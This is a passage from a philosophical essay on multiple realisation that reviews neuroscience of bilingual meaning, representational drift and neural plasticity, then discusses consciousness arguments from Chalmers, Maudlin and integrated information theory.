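Brain scientists can't yet pick out the neural activity that would be the harbourmaster's belief about the ship. But they can give people the same word or story in different languages and compare their brain activity, or follow an animal's neurons for weeks while it repeats a task. The results depend heavily on what is measured. Most studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel three millimetres across contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two thoughts could involve entirely different neurons and still look the same in a scanner.

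McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that brain studies can inform psychology even if, as functionalists hold, the material a mind is made of is inessential. They use chess as an example. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about pawns from their size and shape, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching could learn a good deal from the fact that all the pieces in the front row look alike, even though people can also play with coconuts. Psychologists are like the person trying to work out the rules. The same reasoning counts against Bechtel and Mundale, who took the usefulness of neuroscience to psychology as a reason to reject multiple realisation, because neuroscience could be useful whether or not minds have many realisers.

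### One word in two languages

*Neural coding of speech and language* (Correia, 2015) describes an experiment that Correia and his colleagues first published in 2014. Ten native Dutch speakers who were proficient in English lay in an fMRI scanner and listened to words for four animals in both languages. The words in each pair, such as "horse" and *paard*, sounded nothing alike. To keep the participants attending to meaning, the researchers asked them to press a button whenever they heard a word that was not for an animal.

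The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, on each participant's data. In one test it learned to tell the activity for "horse" from the activity for "duck", then sorted the activity for *paard* and *eend* without further training. Its accuracy was significantly above the 50% expected from guessing in several regions, including the left anterior temporal lobe, where damage can make people lose their knowledge of what words mean. Activity that distinguished words within one language was spread over much more of the brain.

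This is good evidence that some of the activity goes with the meaning and not the sound. But four animals are a very small sample of what people can think about, and a classifier can do better than chance even when the patterns differ a lot. The experiment also didn't require a classifier trained on one participant's brain to work on another's, so it doesn't show that two people have the same pattern for horses.

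Correia, Jansma and colleagues (2015) used the same kind of test in *EEG decoding of spoken words in bilingual listeners*, but with scalp electrodes, which give much better timing. They could tell words apart within a language from about 50 milliseconds after the word began, but across languages only at around 550 to 600 milliseconds. We would expect this if listeners process the sound first and reach a shared meaning later.

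The shared pattern also depends on what people do with the word. In *Neurocognitive mechanisms supporting the generalization of concepts across languages*, people read words in a scanner. A classifier could sort the words by meaning within each language even when people processed them only shallowly, but success across languages depended on deeper processing. Van de Putte, De Baene and colleagues (2018), in *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations*, tested Dutch-French bilinguals who named pictures, read words or listened to them. In each task the researchers could identify the item in one language from brain activity in the other, as with *maan* and *lune*, the Dutch and French words for "moon". But the brain regions that made this possible differed from task to task.

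So even in one person, thoughts of the moon may not all involve the same brain region. An identity theorist can reply that naming a picture and hearing a word are different mental acts, so it is no surprise if they involve different regions. But to support the claim that thoughts of the moon form a single neural kind, the theorist would need to find something that all three tasks have in common.

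### One story in several languages

Single words are a poor sample of ordinary understanding. Honey, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Not Lost in Translation*, used an 11-minute story that a Russian woman told about her own life. Nine native Russian speakers heard the original, and nine English speakers who knew no Russian heard a man read a translation. For each voxel, the researchers correlated each listener's activity over time with the average for the other group, then averaged the nine results:

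R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₉) / 9.

R is 1 if the activity rises and falls in perfect step, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Across large parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes, activity was almost as similar between the two language groups as within one group. When the English speakers listened to the Russian version, which they couldn't understand, their activity matched the Russ
speakers' only in early auditory areas, so the wider match depended on understanding the story.

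It is less clear how much of the story's content the match involves. A region may become active at the same moments in both groups because those moments are exciting or hard to follow, even if it does not represent the same content in both.

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, tied brain activity more closely to what the story says. They used recordings from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language, which was English for 49 of them, Mandarin Chinese for 35 and French for 28. A language model, a program trained to predict words, represents each word in its context as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers used three such models, each trained on only one of the languages. For each voxel they looked for weights that made

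w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

as close as possible to the measured activity, where the x's are the model's numbers and the w's are the weights. They fitted the weights on eight sections of the story and tested them on the ninth. With the English text of that section, weights fitted to an English speaker's brain predicted the activity of other English speakers, and also that of French and Chinese speakers who heard the passage in their own languages. The predictions were slightly worse across languages, mainly in areas that process speech sounds.

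Unlike Correia's experiment, this one compares different people's brains, which is what a type identity theory about human beings needs. However, Zada and colleagues used a single children's book, in professional translations meant to keep its meaning. They also describe the match between languages as far from perfect. The 768 numbers also reflect grammar and how common a word is, so some of what the brains share may not be content.

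Languages share more than meanings. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* used electrode recordings from eight people fluent in Spanish and English. At 64 of 67 electrodes, responses to speech sounds were significantly correlated between the two languages. *A Shared Neural Mechanism for Abstract Grammatical Computations across Languages in Bilinguals* (Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta, 2026) reports a shared mechanism for grammar, based on the brain's magnetic fields as Spanish-English bilinguals produced singular and plural nouns. Researchers who find activity common to two languages therefore still have to show that it relates to meaning, as Honey and colleagues did by playing Russian to people who couldn't understand it.

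Catherine Chen and colleagues scanned English-Chinese bilinguals reading stories in each language. According to Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026), the neural representations of meaning were largely shared, but finer differences between the languages systematically altered them. We could call this one thought with two neural patterns or two slightly different thoughts, depending again on how finely we distinguish thoughts.

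### Reading, listening and signing

A change of medium within one language is closer to the change from flags to ink. In *The Representation of Semantic Information Across Human Cerebral Cortex During Listening Versus Reading Is Invariant to Stimulus Modality* (2019), Fatma Deniz and colleagues scanned nine people while they listened to stories and while they read them, one word at a time and at the speaker's pace. The researchers fitted models with weights for each voxel, much as Zada and colleagues later did. A model fitted to a person's brain activity during listening could predict their activity during reading, and the reverse. Outside the areas that handle sights and sounds, the voxels responded to much the same kinds of meaning in both cases.

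When studies compare print with speech, people may silently pronounce what they read, so a shared pattern could belong to the spoken word and not to its meaning. Sign language offers a way around this problem. *Sign and Speech Share Partially Overlapping Conceptual Representations* reports brain scans of hearing people who grew up with both sign and speech, and who were presented with nine items that were fruits, animals or means of transport. The patterns for these broad categories were similar in sign and speech, but the patterns for individual items were not. The shared content was therefore something like "fruit" and not "apple". This is a reason not to assume that a shared pattern is as specific as the thought, although with only nine items the experiment may have missed a finer resemblance.

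People who hear the same story in the same language also differ. In *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings*, researchers asked listeners to list the words that parts of a story brought to mind. Some pairs of listeners gave very similar lists, and others gave very different ones. *Processing of an Audiobook in the Human Brain* compares people from Finnish and Russian families who heard the same audiobook, and reports that in some brain areas responses were more alike within one group than within the other. Such differences count as multiple realisation only if the listeners had the same thoughts, which hearing the same audiobook doesn't guarantee.

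### Single neurons in bilingual patients

Scanners can't show whether the same neurons are active for a word and its translation. In 2026, a team at Baylor College of Medicine and other institutions published recordings from hundreds of individual neurons in the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory. The recordings came from four people who had learned both English and Spanish by about the age of five and had electrodes in their brains to treat severe epilepsy. All four listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts during the recordings, and two also read phrases aloud and held conversations in both languages.

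In *The tower that never fell*, Yan (2026), the study's lead author, explains that the researchers first looked for cells that responded alike to a word and its translation, such as "friends" and *amigos*. They found only a handful in every hundred. Most neurons responded to one set of meanings in English and to a largely different set in Spanish. But when the researchers treated the activity of all the neurons for each word as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, the distances between words were much the same in the two languages, so if "cat" was close to "dog", *gato* was close to *perro*.

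An invented example with two neurons shows how both findings can be true. Each number is a neuron's activity above or below its usual level.

| English word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Spanish word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 1 | gato | −1 | 4 |
| dog | 3 | 2 | perro | −2 | 3 |
| galaxy | −3 | 0 | galaxia | 0 | −3 |

Neuron 1 is very active for the animals and quiet for the galaxy in English, but it responds about equally to all three in Spanish. Yet in both languages the distance from "cat" to "dog" is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, and the distance from "cat" to "galaxy" is √(7² + 1²), or about 7.1. The distances match because the Spanish points are the English ones rotated 90 degrees about the origin, and a rotation changes the coordinates without changing any distance.

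*Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers could use such a rotation to predict the response to a Spanish word they had left out when calculating the rotation. This matters for the complaint that one can always make minds and brains match by adjusting how one sorts them, because a rotation is a limited adjustment and could have failed on the new words.

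Identity theorists and functionalists can both use this result. An identity theorist can say that the neural kind is the pattern across the whole population, which stays the same even though the cells that respond to each word differ. A functionalist can say that the same word meaning has two realisations in one head, which share only an abstract structure.

I think the functionalist has the better of this particular exchange.

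The preserved distances are between the points for a whole vocabulary, and the thought of a cat on one occasion is just one of those points. It is the point for "cat" because of its position relative to the points for dogs, galaxies and everything else, most of which the person isn't thinking about at the time. That relative position is closer to a functional role than to a physical feature of the brain activity on that occasion.

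It is also uncertain whether this activity is closely related to understanding. People with severe damage to the hippocampus usually have great trouble forming new memories but still understand ordinary words. One of the four patients was under general anaesthesia, after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe, and Dolan reports that this patient's data largely matched the others'. If the shared arrangement appears in someone who is unconscious, a brain can have it without the person having the corresponding thoughts. The evidence also comes from only four patients and two related languages, which is a small basis for a general theory.

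### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

Fodor suggested that one person might use different neurological structures for the same function at different times. Something similar happens in mice. *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (Laura Driscoll and colleagues, 2017) describes mice trained to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right according to what they saw on the walls. The researchers followed the same cells for weeks, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Each cell tended to be active at a particular point in the maze on one type of trial. These preferences were mostly stable within a day, but over several weeks most of the cells lost their preference, gained one or changed it. The mice performed the task well throughout.

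The neural activity evoked by the same stimulus can change over time, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Carl Schoonover and colleagues presented mice with the same odours over several weeks. A classifier trained on the first day's activity did little better than chance at identifying the odours after 32 days. Unnoticed changes in the mice's surroundings or movements might explain such drift. Jason Climer and colleagues tested this in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025), using virtual reality to control what mice saw, heard and smelled. They found that differences in surroundings or behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. More excitable neurons drifted less.

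These experiments rule out any theory that identifies a content with the activity of particular cells, at least in these parts of a mouse's brain. Identity theorists rarely hold such a theory, and there is some evidence for stability in the joint activity of many neurons. Juan Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, recorded for up to two years from the motor areas of monkeys making the same reaching movements. The recorded neurons changed, but after the researchers mathematically aligned the activity from different days, the joint pattern for a given movement was nearly the same.

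An alignment that researchers calculate doesn't help the animal unless its brain does something similar. Michael Rule and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, using recordings from mice in the T-maze. They found that much of the drift would not affect a fixed way of reading the activity, but the rest would steadily make it less accurate. They calculated that small, biologically realistic changes in the connections between neurons could correct for this. It is as if the lookout replaced one flag each week and the clerk updated the code book to match. The clerk would still read the reports correctly after a year, when none of the original flags were in use.

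Drift is a fairly good candidate for multiple realisation on Polger and Shapiro's conditions, because it changes the cells' preferences, which are part of what makes their activity carry "turn left". An identity theorist can object that drift happens all the time in healthy animals and is therefore normal variation within one kind of brain state. But this objection assumes that someone has identified that kind, and so far the best candidates are patterns that appear only after alignment.

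### Different circuits with one rhythm

Cells and connections with different properties can produce the same pattern of activity. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) showed this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, using a model of a small circuit that controls rhythmic movements of a lobster's stomach. The circuit has three types of cell, which fire in a fixed order. The researchers simulated more than 20 million versions with different cell properties and connection strengths, then compared each version's rhythm with recordings from real animals. About 450,000, or 2 per cent, fell within the natural range. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms but very different settings. For instance, a connection could be strong in one version and weak in another, with other differences making up for it.

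In real crabs, too, David Schulz and colleagues (2006) found that some electrical properties of the same identified neuron varied two- to fourfold between animals. Neuroscientists therefore can't assume that the same rhythm always has the same causes.

An identity theorist can compare these circuits to two analogue watches with slightly different springs, since they have the same types of cell and connection in different strengths. The comparison works better for two crabs, whose circuits share a plan, than it would for a crab and a machine. The differences also matter when conditions change. Lamont Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed the corresponding circuit in crabs and found that the rhythm held up over a wide range of temperatures, then broke down in ways that varied from animal to animal. If a circuit's role includes what it would do in the heat, two circuits with the same rhythm at ordinary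 temperatures may not have exactly the same role. Functionalists who want to cite this research as an example of one role with many realisers have to leave extreme conditions out of the role. The research also concerns a stomach rhythm rather than a belief, so it shows only that neural tissue allows this sort of variety.

### After injury or loss of sight

A standard argument for multiple realisation has long relied on plasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. If a stroke destroys language areas in the left hemisphere and the patient later speaks again, a new region seems to have taken over the old function. Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, argue that such cases support the identity theory instead.

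Maimon and Hemmo mainly argue that the new region relies on what was there already. In a healthy brain, the left hemisphere's language areas inhibit matching areas on the right. A stroke can lift this inhibition, so that in the following months the right side becomes active when the patient uses language. This uncovers existing connections rather than creating a new mechanism. The recovery is limited, and patients usually do best when the surviving parts of the left hemisphere start working again. Maimon and Hemmo conclude that the patient's abilities are the same as before only to the extent that the neural mechanisms are the same.

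The evidence about recovery is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that another region can simply take over. The argument about existing connections is weaker, because it explains how the right hemisphere came to be active, not what it does. A region whose connections were already in place could still work differently from the one that normally does the job. Maimon and Hemmo also define multiple realisation more strictly than Polger and Shapiro do, requiring that the realisers share no relevant physical property. All regions of cortex have neurons, synapses and chemical signals. These features are common to seeing, speaking and planning, so they can't be what makes some activity a case of understanding a sentence. If they counted as relevant, it would be hard to see how one brain could ever realise a mental state in two ways.

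Overgaard and Mogensen (2011), in *A framework for the study of multiple realizations*, distinguish several things that might happen in recovery. The brain might build a copy of the lost circuit in a new place, so the function would still have only one kind of circuit. They think this is unlikely in adults, because substances that stabilise mature circuits seem to prevent the brain from rebuilding them. The patient might instead perform the old task by a different mental route, as someone who has forgotten a phone number might look it up. The behaviour would then look the same, but both the mental process and the brain process would differ. Recovery would be a case of multiple realisation only if the mental process were the same and the circuit were different, and tests that measure how many words a patient can produce don't show whether this is so.

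Correia notes that bilinguals who lose the ability to recognise words after a brain injury typically lose it in both languages, which suggests a shared basis. But *Navigating the Complexity of Bilingual Aphasia*, a review of language loss after brain damage, describes cases in which one language is selectively preserved, and concludes that the evidence points to a mix of shared and separate arrangements. Since a patient might lose one language through damage to its words or to the ability to select them, with the meanings intact, these cases are better evidence about access to content than about the content itself.

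When blind people read braille, their primary visual cortex becomes active. The same happened when sighted people felt braille after wearing blindfolds for several days, and the activity stopped almost as soon as they took the blindfolds off. That is too fast for new connections to grow, so Maimon and Hemmo infer that the connections were there all along. They also argue that if the blind reader has the same kind of experience as someone who sees, the same experience goes with the same brain activity, but if the experience is different, one kind of activity goes with two kinds of experience. The second case would mean that mental states don't depend on brain states alone.

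The second half of the dilemma doesn't follow. Two brains can both fit the coarse description "activity in the visual cortex" and still differ in the pattern of that activity and in what the rest of the brain is doing. A physicalist needs the brains to differ only somewhere, and the same large area can be active in both.

A better test would hold the task constant. Overgaard and Mogensen describe an experiment by Maurice Ptito and colleagues (2005) in which people learned to judge the orientation of letters from patterns of electrical stimulation on the body. Blind participants and blindfolded sighted participants learned equally well. Both groups used brain areas that process touch, but only the blind group also used areas that normally process vision. This looks more like one ability with two neural bases, although the two groups may have done the task in different ways.

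### What successful decoding leaves open

Many of these studies depend on decoding, which means working out from brain activity what a person saw, heard or did. Successful decoding shows that the activity differs systematically from one content to another, but not that the brain uses the difference.

A classifier applied to brain activity may pick up a side effect. Suppose the lookout's flags are made of cloth of different weights. An engineer could learn to tell a ship's nationality from the tension in the rope, perhaps perfectly. But no clerk looks at the rope, and the report would be unchanged if all the flags weighed the same. Similarly, the classifier in Correia's experiment could identify from activity in visual areas which animal a person had heard about, perhaps because people pictured the animals. The picture might accompany understanding without being part of it. With fMRI, the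 classifier also works on blood oxygen averaged over a voxel, while neurons respond to signals from other neurons.

*Decoding the Brain*, by Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein (2019), criticises the common assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern, the pattern represents that information for the brain. An earlier experiment by Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher (2007), *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, shows why the assumption is risky. They could use activity in either of two parts of the visual system to tell what category of shape people were looking at, but only one part had a clearer pattern when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes. There was no sign that people's answers depended on the information in the other part.

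This affects both sides of the dispute. The preserved distances in the bilingual patients support an identity theory only if they play a part in understanding. Yan describes English and Spanish as having different "readout axes", but the researchers calculated these directions, and the recordings don't show that any other part of the brain reads the activity along them. Drift supports multiple realisation only if the changing cells help to produce the behaviour. If the mouse's decision depended on a few stable cells, the changes in the others would be irrelevant. Stronger evidence comes from intervening, for example by stimulating or silencing the activity and seeing whether the person or animal then understands or does something different. Researchers can rarely do this precisely enough in human brains.

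### Shared features in language models

Researchers can inspect and change every internal value in a language model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept or operation. Some features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while others were specific to the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, the model gave a synonym, still in the right language. This shows that the model uses the shared features, which decoding alone could not have shown. The evidence covers only a few short prompts in one model.

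Such findings are weaker evidence about brains. Zada and colleagues compared their three single-language models directly, after rotating one model's representations to line up with another's. The correlation between them rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.15 in the later middle layers, measured against untrained models. The resemblance is modest, but since the models had no language in common, it must come from similarities in what people write about and how they write. Brains may resemble one another, and resemble models, for the same reason. Yan and colleagues found that distances between words in the hippocampus partly matched those in mBERT, a model trained on about 100 languages, although the model was more sensitive to spelling. The match shows that neurons and a computer program can arrange meanings similarly, but not that they arrive at the arrangement or use it in the same way,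 and it is no evidence that the program understands anything.

It does create a difficulty for identity theorists who rely on a coarse grain. McGrath and Russin point out that if one sorted artificial networks partly by function, as Bechtel and Mundale say neuroscientists sort brain areas, a network could have a "prefrontal cortex" just because part of it did the job of one. The identity theory would then survive only by turning brain states into the abstract, functional states that Putnam and Fodor had in mind. The same problem arises if distances between words are what all brains with a given content have in common. An identity theorist can avoid it by requiring that neurons produce the pattern, but then has to explain why neurons matter. McGrath and Russin accept that nobody has yet conclusively shown that a particular network realises a human mental capacity. Showing this would take more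 than a resemblance in behaviour or internal structure.

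## Whether experience can change medium as messages do

Suppose the harbourmaster has a toothache and a clerk reports it to a dentist in Morse code. The dentist then believes that the harbourmaster has a toothache, so the content of the message has got through, but the toothache itself has not. For the toothache to change medium, it would have to keep feeling the same to the harbourmaster while something other than neurons did what his neurons do now.

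Evidence about content doesn't show whether experience can change medium. The harbourmaster learns the same thing whether he sees that the quay is wet or feels it with his hand, but the two experiences are very different. A moisture gauge can also register that the quay is wet, presumably without feeling anything. So even if one content can occur in many kinds of carrier, an experience with that content might change or disappear when the carrier changes. Dubrovsky avoids this problem only by assuming that experiences are information. Anyone who doesn't assume this needs a separate argument, and the best-known one is a thought experiment about replacing a brain cell by cell.

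### Replacing neurons with chips

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. Functional organisation means how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. The grain must be fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any circumstances, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons probably suffices. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin doesn't share the experiences of one who is awake.

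Chalmers argues by assuming the opposite. He supposes that Robot has the same organisation as he does, with silicon chips in place of neurons, but feels nothing. He then imagines surgeons turning his brain into a copy of Robot's. They replace one neuron with a chip that responds to electrical and chemical signals with the same signals the neuron would have sent. Then they replace its neighbour, let the two chips communicate digitally, and carry on until no neurons are left. Throughout, Chalmers is at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms in front of him and a throbbing headache. At every stage he behaves as he would have with his original brain.

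If Robot feels nothing, the headache must disappear at some point. It might vanish all at once, in which case the surgeons could turn a whole field of rich experience on and off by swapping a single neuron with its chip. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law of nature has such an abrupt break. Or the headache might fade. Halfway through the replacement, there would be a person, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who sees a tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red and feels only a mild twinge. But since Joe's organisation hasn't changed, he still says that the uniforms are vivid and his head is throbbing. Joe is awake, attentive and rational, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Some blind patients with brain damage do insist that they can see, but their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired. Chalmers finds both a sudden break and a being like Joe so implausible that he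 concludes that Robot has experiences too.

John Searle had suggested that the patient would instead go blind, want to cry out, and hear his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could constitute this horror. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when he was enjoying the game, and Searle would hardly attribute the horror to the chips.

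The argument so far doesn't show that Robot's experiences are like ours, because Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. If the experience changes from red to blue as the surgeons work, then somewhere in the series there are two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines that surgeons build the silicon version of that tenth, install it in his head beside the original, and give him a switch to flip between the two. The apple on his desk would turn from red to blue and back, and he would notice nothing, because everything involved in noticing would go on as before. Chalmers allows that this argument doesn't rule out changes that are too slight to notice or that occur at the unattended edge of vision.

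Chalmers offers his conclusion as a law of nature, not a truth of logic. He thinks an unconscious Robot is conceivable, and that some dualists could accept his principle as readily as physicalists. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a toothache *is* a functional state.

### What the replacement argument takes for granted

Joe is a problem only if a rational being can't be badly wrong about its own experience. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Ned Block's objection that something is wrong with Joe, because whatever he uses to introspect is misfiring. Chalmers says that Joe is working normally because his organisation is normal, but whether normal organisation is enough is the point in dispute. Also, all our evidence that people are good judges of their own experience comes from beings with ordinary neurons.

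Installing the switch wouldn't settle the matter either. The replacement circuit guarantees that the patient would report no change whether or not the colours had changed, so the report can't favour either hypothesis. Chalmers also predicts this report, but thinks it would be hard to dispute as evidence.

The reasoning also seems to extend further than Chalmers wants. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines replacing the visual part of the brain with an enormous spreadsheet that lists, for every possible pattern of incoming signals, the signals to send out and the sheet to consult next. The spreadsheet works nothing like neurons, but the rest of the brain receives the same signals. Pelczar argues that the person's beliefs would therefore stay the same, and that since anyone would have to notice a sudden change in what they see, what the person sees would stay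 the same too. Pelczar welcomes this result and concludes that a brain's inputs and outputs fix its experiences, whatever happens in between. Chalmers could reply that some beliefs about what one sees depend on processing inside the visual areas, which the spreadsheet leaves out. But he would then need to explain why this processing matters to belief when nothing outside those areas can detect its absence.

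Mogensen answers that experience need not fade or stop at a definite point. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that the pattern must occur in neural tissue. When chips have replaced half of Joe's neurons, there may be no fact about whether the pattern still counts as brain activity, and so no fact about whether Joe is conscious. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one speck at a time. At some stage it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. In the same way, Joe never has a faint pink experience in place of a bright red one.

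This answer has two drawbacks. It requires accepting that a being can be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, which Chalmers and many others find hard to believe. It also requires accepting that the neurons for a single sense, such as hearing, support experience only as part of the whole pattern. Otherwise surgeons could begin with all the neurons for vision and produce someone who still hears the crowd but has gone blind without noticing.

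Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. On their view, experience would stop at a definite point, and Mogensen compares experience with messages to make this less strange. Suppose someone repeatedly writes in pencil that Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter, but each sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow, until the pencil marks are too faint to form a sentence at all. An experience might likewise present the uniforms as bright red until its carrier gives out. Functionalists usually separate content from carrier to show that the carrier's material is unimportant. Here the same separation explains how the material could matter without anyone ever feeling an experience fade.

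### Maudlin's idle machinery

The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked a more abstract theory, on which running the right program is enough for experience. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. There is a program such that any machine running it on a certain input has, say, a toothache while it does so.
2. A machine that isn't carrying out any non-trivial computation has no experiences.
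3. What a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time, so adding an object that does nothing and touches nothing makes no difference.

To show the conflict, Maudlin looks for the machine that could run the program with the least activity. He starts with an ordinary clockwork machine, Klara, which stores 1s and 0s as full and empty water troughs in a row. At each step Klara checks a trough, fills or empties it if the program requires it, and moves to another. Suppose the run with the toothache takes a thousand steps. Maudlin then builds the least active machine, Olympia, in three stages.

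First, an engineer notes which trough Klara visits at each step of that run and rearranges the troughs in the order of her visits. If Klara visits a trough twice, the engineer puts a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe so that they fill and empty together.

Next, the engineer builds an arm that travels once along the row, filling and emptying troughs just as Klara did. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't computing anything of interest and, by claim 2, has no toothache.

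Finally, the engineer adds the missing ability to respond correctly to other inputs. Each trough gets a float that moves only if the water level differs from the level in Klara's run. A chain connects the float to a complete copy of Klara, which a wooden block holds still in the state Klara was in at that step. If the level is wrong, the float pulls out the block, the arm stops and the copy takes over.

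Olympia now does the right thing for every input and so runs Klara's program. By claim 1, Olympia has a toothache on the original input. But on that input no float moves, the chains hang slack, and none of the copies turns a gear. Only the arm is active, and by claim 3 the motionless copies can't add a toothache to the arm's activity.

Maudlin sharpens the conflict with two small changes. Suppose someone hangs a thin strip of metal, touching nothing, between the gears of each copy. The copies would now jam if anything released them, so Olympia would no longer be running the program and the toothache should stop. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. On the day they become too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache should stop too, although the arm moves exactly as it did the day before. One could defend claim 1 by saying that a difference in what *would* happen is already a difference in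 physical activity. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball table. Removing pins that the ball never comes near would change how other shots go, but this ball's motion would stay exactly the same.

Putnam's rock was a weaker case because it matched a program only on paper. Olympia really would respond correctly to other inputs, so Chalmers's requirement that a system satisfy conditionals about such inputs doesn't rule Olympia out. *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* points out that Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on the claim that any complex object runs every program.

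The main reply is that computing consists in what the working parts do because of how they are built. A parity checker's relay flips when a pulse arrives because of its coil and spring. A spare relay kept in a cupboard in case the first one fails plays no part in today's calculation. On this view the copies of Klara aren't part of the computation on the original input either, so jamming them or rusting their chains doesn't affect that computation. But the view also implies that a machine can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on others. Its defenders then have to explain why the arm alone, which handles one input perfectly, isn't already running the program. *Conscious Computations* argues instead that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations.

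Maudlin's argument counts much less against Chalmers's principle. Klara's gears push one another around, while Olympia's arm only moves along a row, so the two machines have the same program, but their parts are organised differently. Maudlin says that silicon and hydraulic brains might be conscious if they kept the brain's pattern of causal interaction. He thinks the computational theory goes wrong by abstracting one step further, from what the parts do to one another to what they would have done in other circumstances.

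### Integrated information theory

One can also escape Maudlin's conflict by giving up claim 3, as defenders of integrated information theory do. They hold that a system's inactive parts help determine its experience. They start with axioms about what any experience is like and derive a measure, Φ (phi), of how far a physical system's causes and effects form a single whole. On their view, a system's experience depends on this causal structure. Their "information" differs from both Shannon's quantity and the content of a message, and a system could have a high Φ without carrying a report about anything.

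Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from the theory's proponents. Three devices, each made of three on-off units, give an output after counting eight 1s. All three go through a cycle of eight overall states, so one machine table describes them all. But their units are connected differently. When the first unit is on and the other two are off, one device has a high Φ, another has a lower Φ, and the third splits into two smaller systems with very little Φ rather than forming a single system. If experience depends on this structure, devices that do the same job can differ in what they experience.

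The difference can even be between some experience and none. A network in which signals only travel forwards has a Φ of zero, yet it can reproduce any match between inputs and outputs. For example, a relay checks the harbour's eight switches one after another, and its next state depends on its last. Seven gates in a row could do the same check, with the first comparing two switches and each later gate comparing the result so far with the next switch. The row would give the right answer for every setting, but no gate affects any gate before it, so on this theory the row can't have any experience. Proponents similarly say that a brain simulated on an ordinary computer would have a low Φ, however faithful the simulation, because the simulated parts interact only through a processor that works one step at a time.

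This need not conflict with Chalmers's view of the patient whose neurons are replaced by chips. If the chips affect one another as the neurons did, the causal structure may survive. But Chalmers also thinks his argument applies when one person keeps a written record of every neuron's state and updates the records by hand. He holds that the organisation survives among the marks on paper, and the experience with it. On integrated information theory the experience does not survive, because every effect of one record on another goes through the person doing the updating. Both sides hold that organisation matters rather than material, but they disagree about which kind of organisation matters and how finely to describe it.

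Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how much can depend on this choice. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical, from outward behaviour through computation and causal structure to the living organism and its surroundings. When they applied the scheme to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they weighted the levels and read the evidence. They present this range as a measure of how sensitive the answer is to assumptions, not as an estimate.

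Joe's case also raises a problem for integrated information theory. A conscious system and a network with a Φ of zero could give identical reports about their headaches, so such reports can't be used to test the theory on anything other than the creatures we already take to be conscious.

### How many toothaches

Two copies of the log-book carry one report about the ship, but two people with exactly similar toothaches have two toothaches, because we count reports by type and pains by token. The slicing problem, which Campero and colleagues trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is how to count experiences if running a program is enough to produce them.

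One version uses a computer that runs on water. A stream in a pipe is a 1 and a dry pipe is a 0. In one kind of gate, two streams that collide drop into a cup and flow on, while a single stream shoots past the cup and drains away, so there is an output only when both inputs are on. Swapping the cup and the drain gives an output only when exactly one input is on. Enough of these gates can carry out any digital computation. The pipes and gates lie flat and have the same shape all the way through, like letters cut out of a thick board. At the press of a button, a thin sheet slides in parallel to the face of the board and divides every pipe and gate into a front half and a back half. Both halves keep working, and dye in the front never reaches the back. Another press removes the sheet, and the water runs together again.

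Suppose the program produces a toothache. If we count tokens, the sheet turns one toothache into two. Halving every layer ten times would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, toothaches without any extra water.

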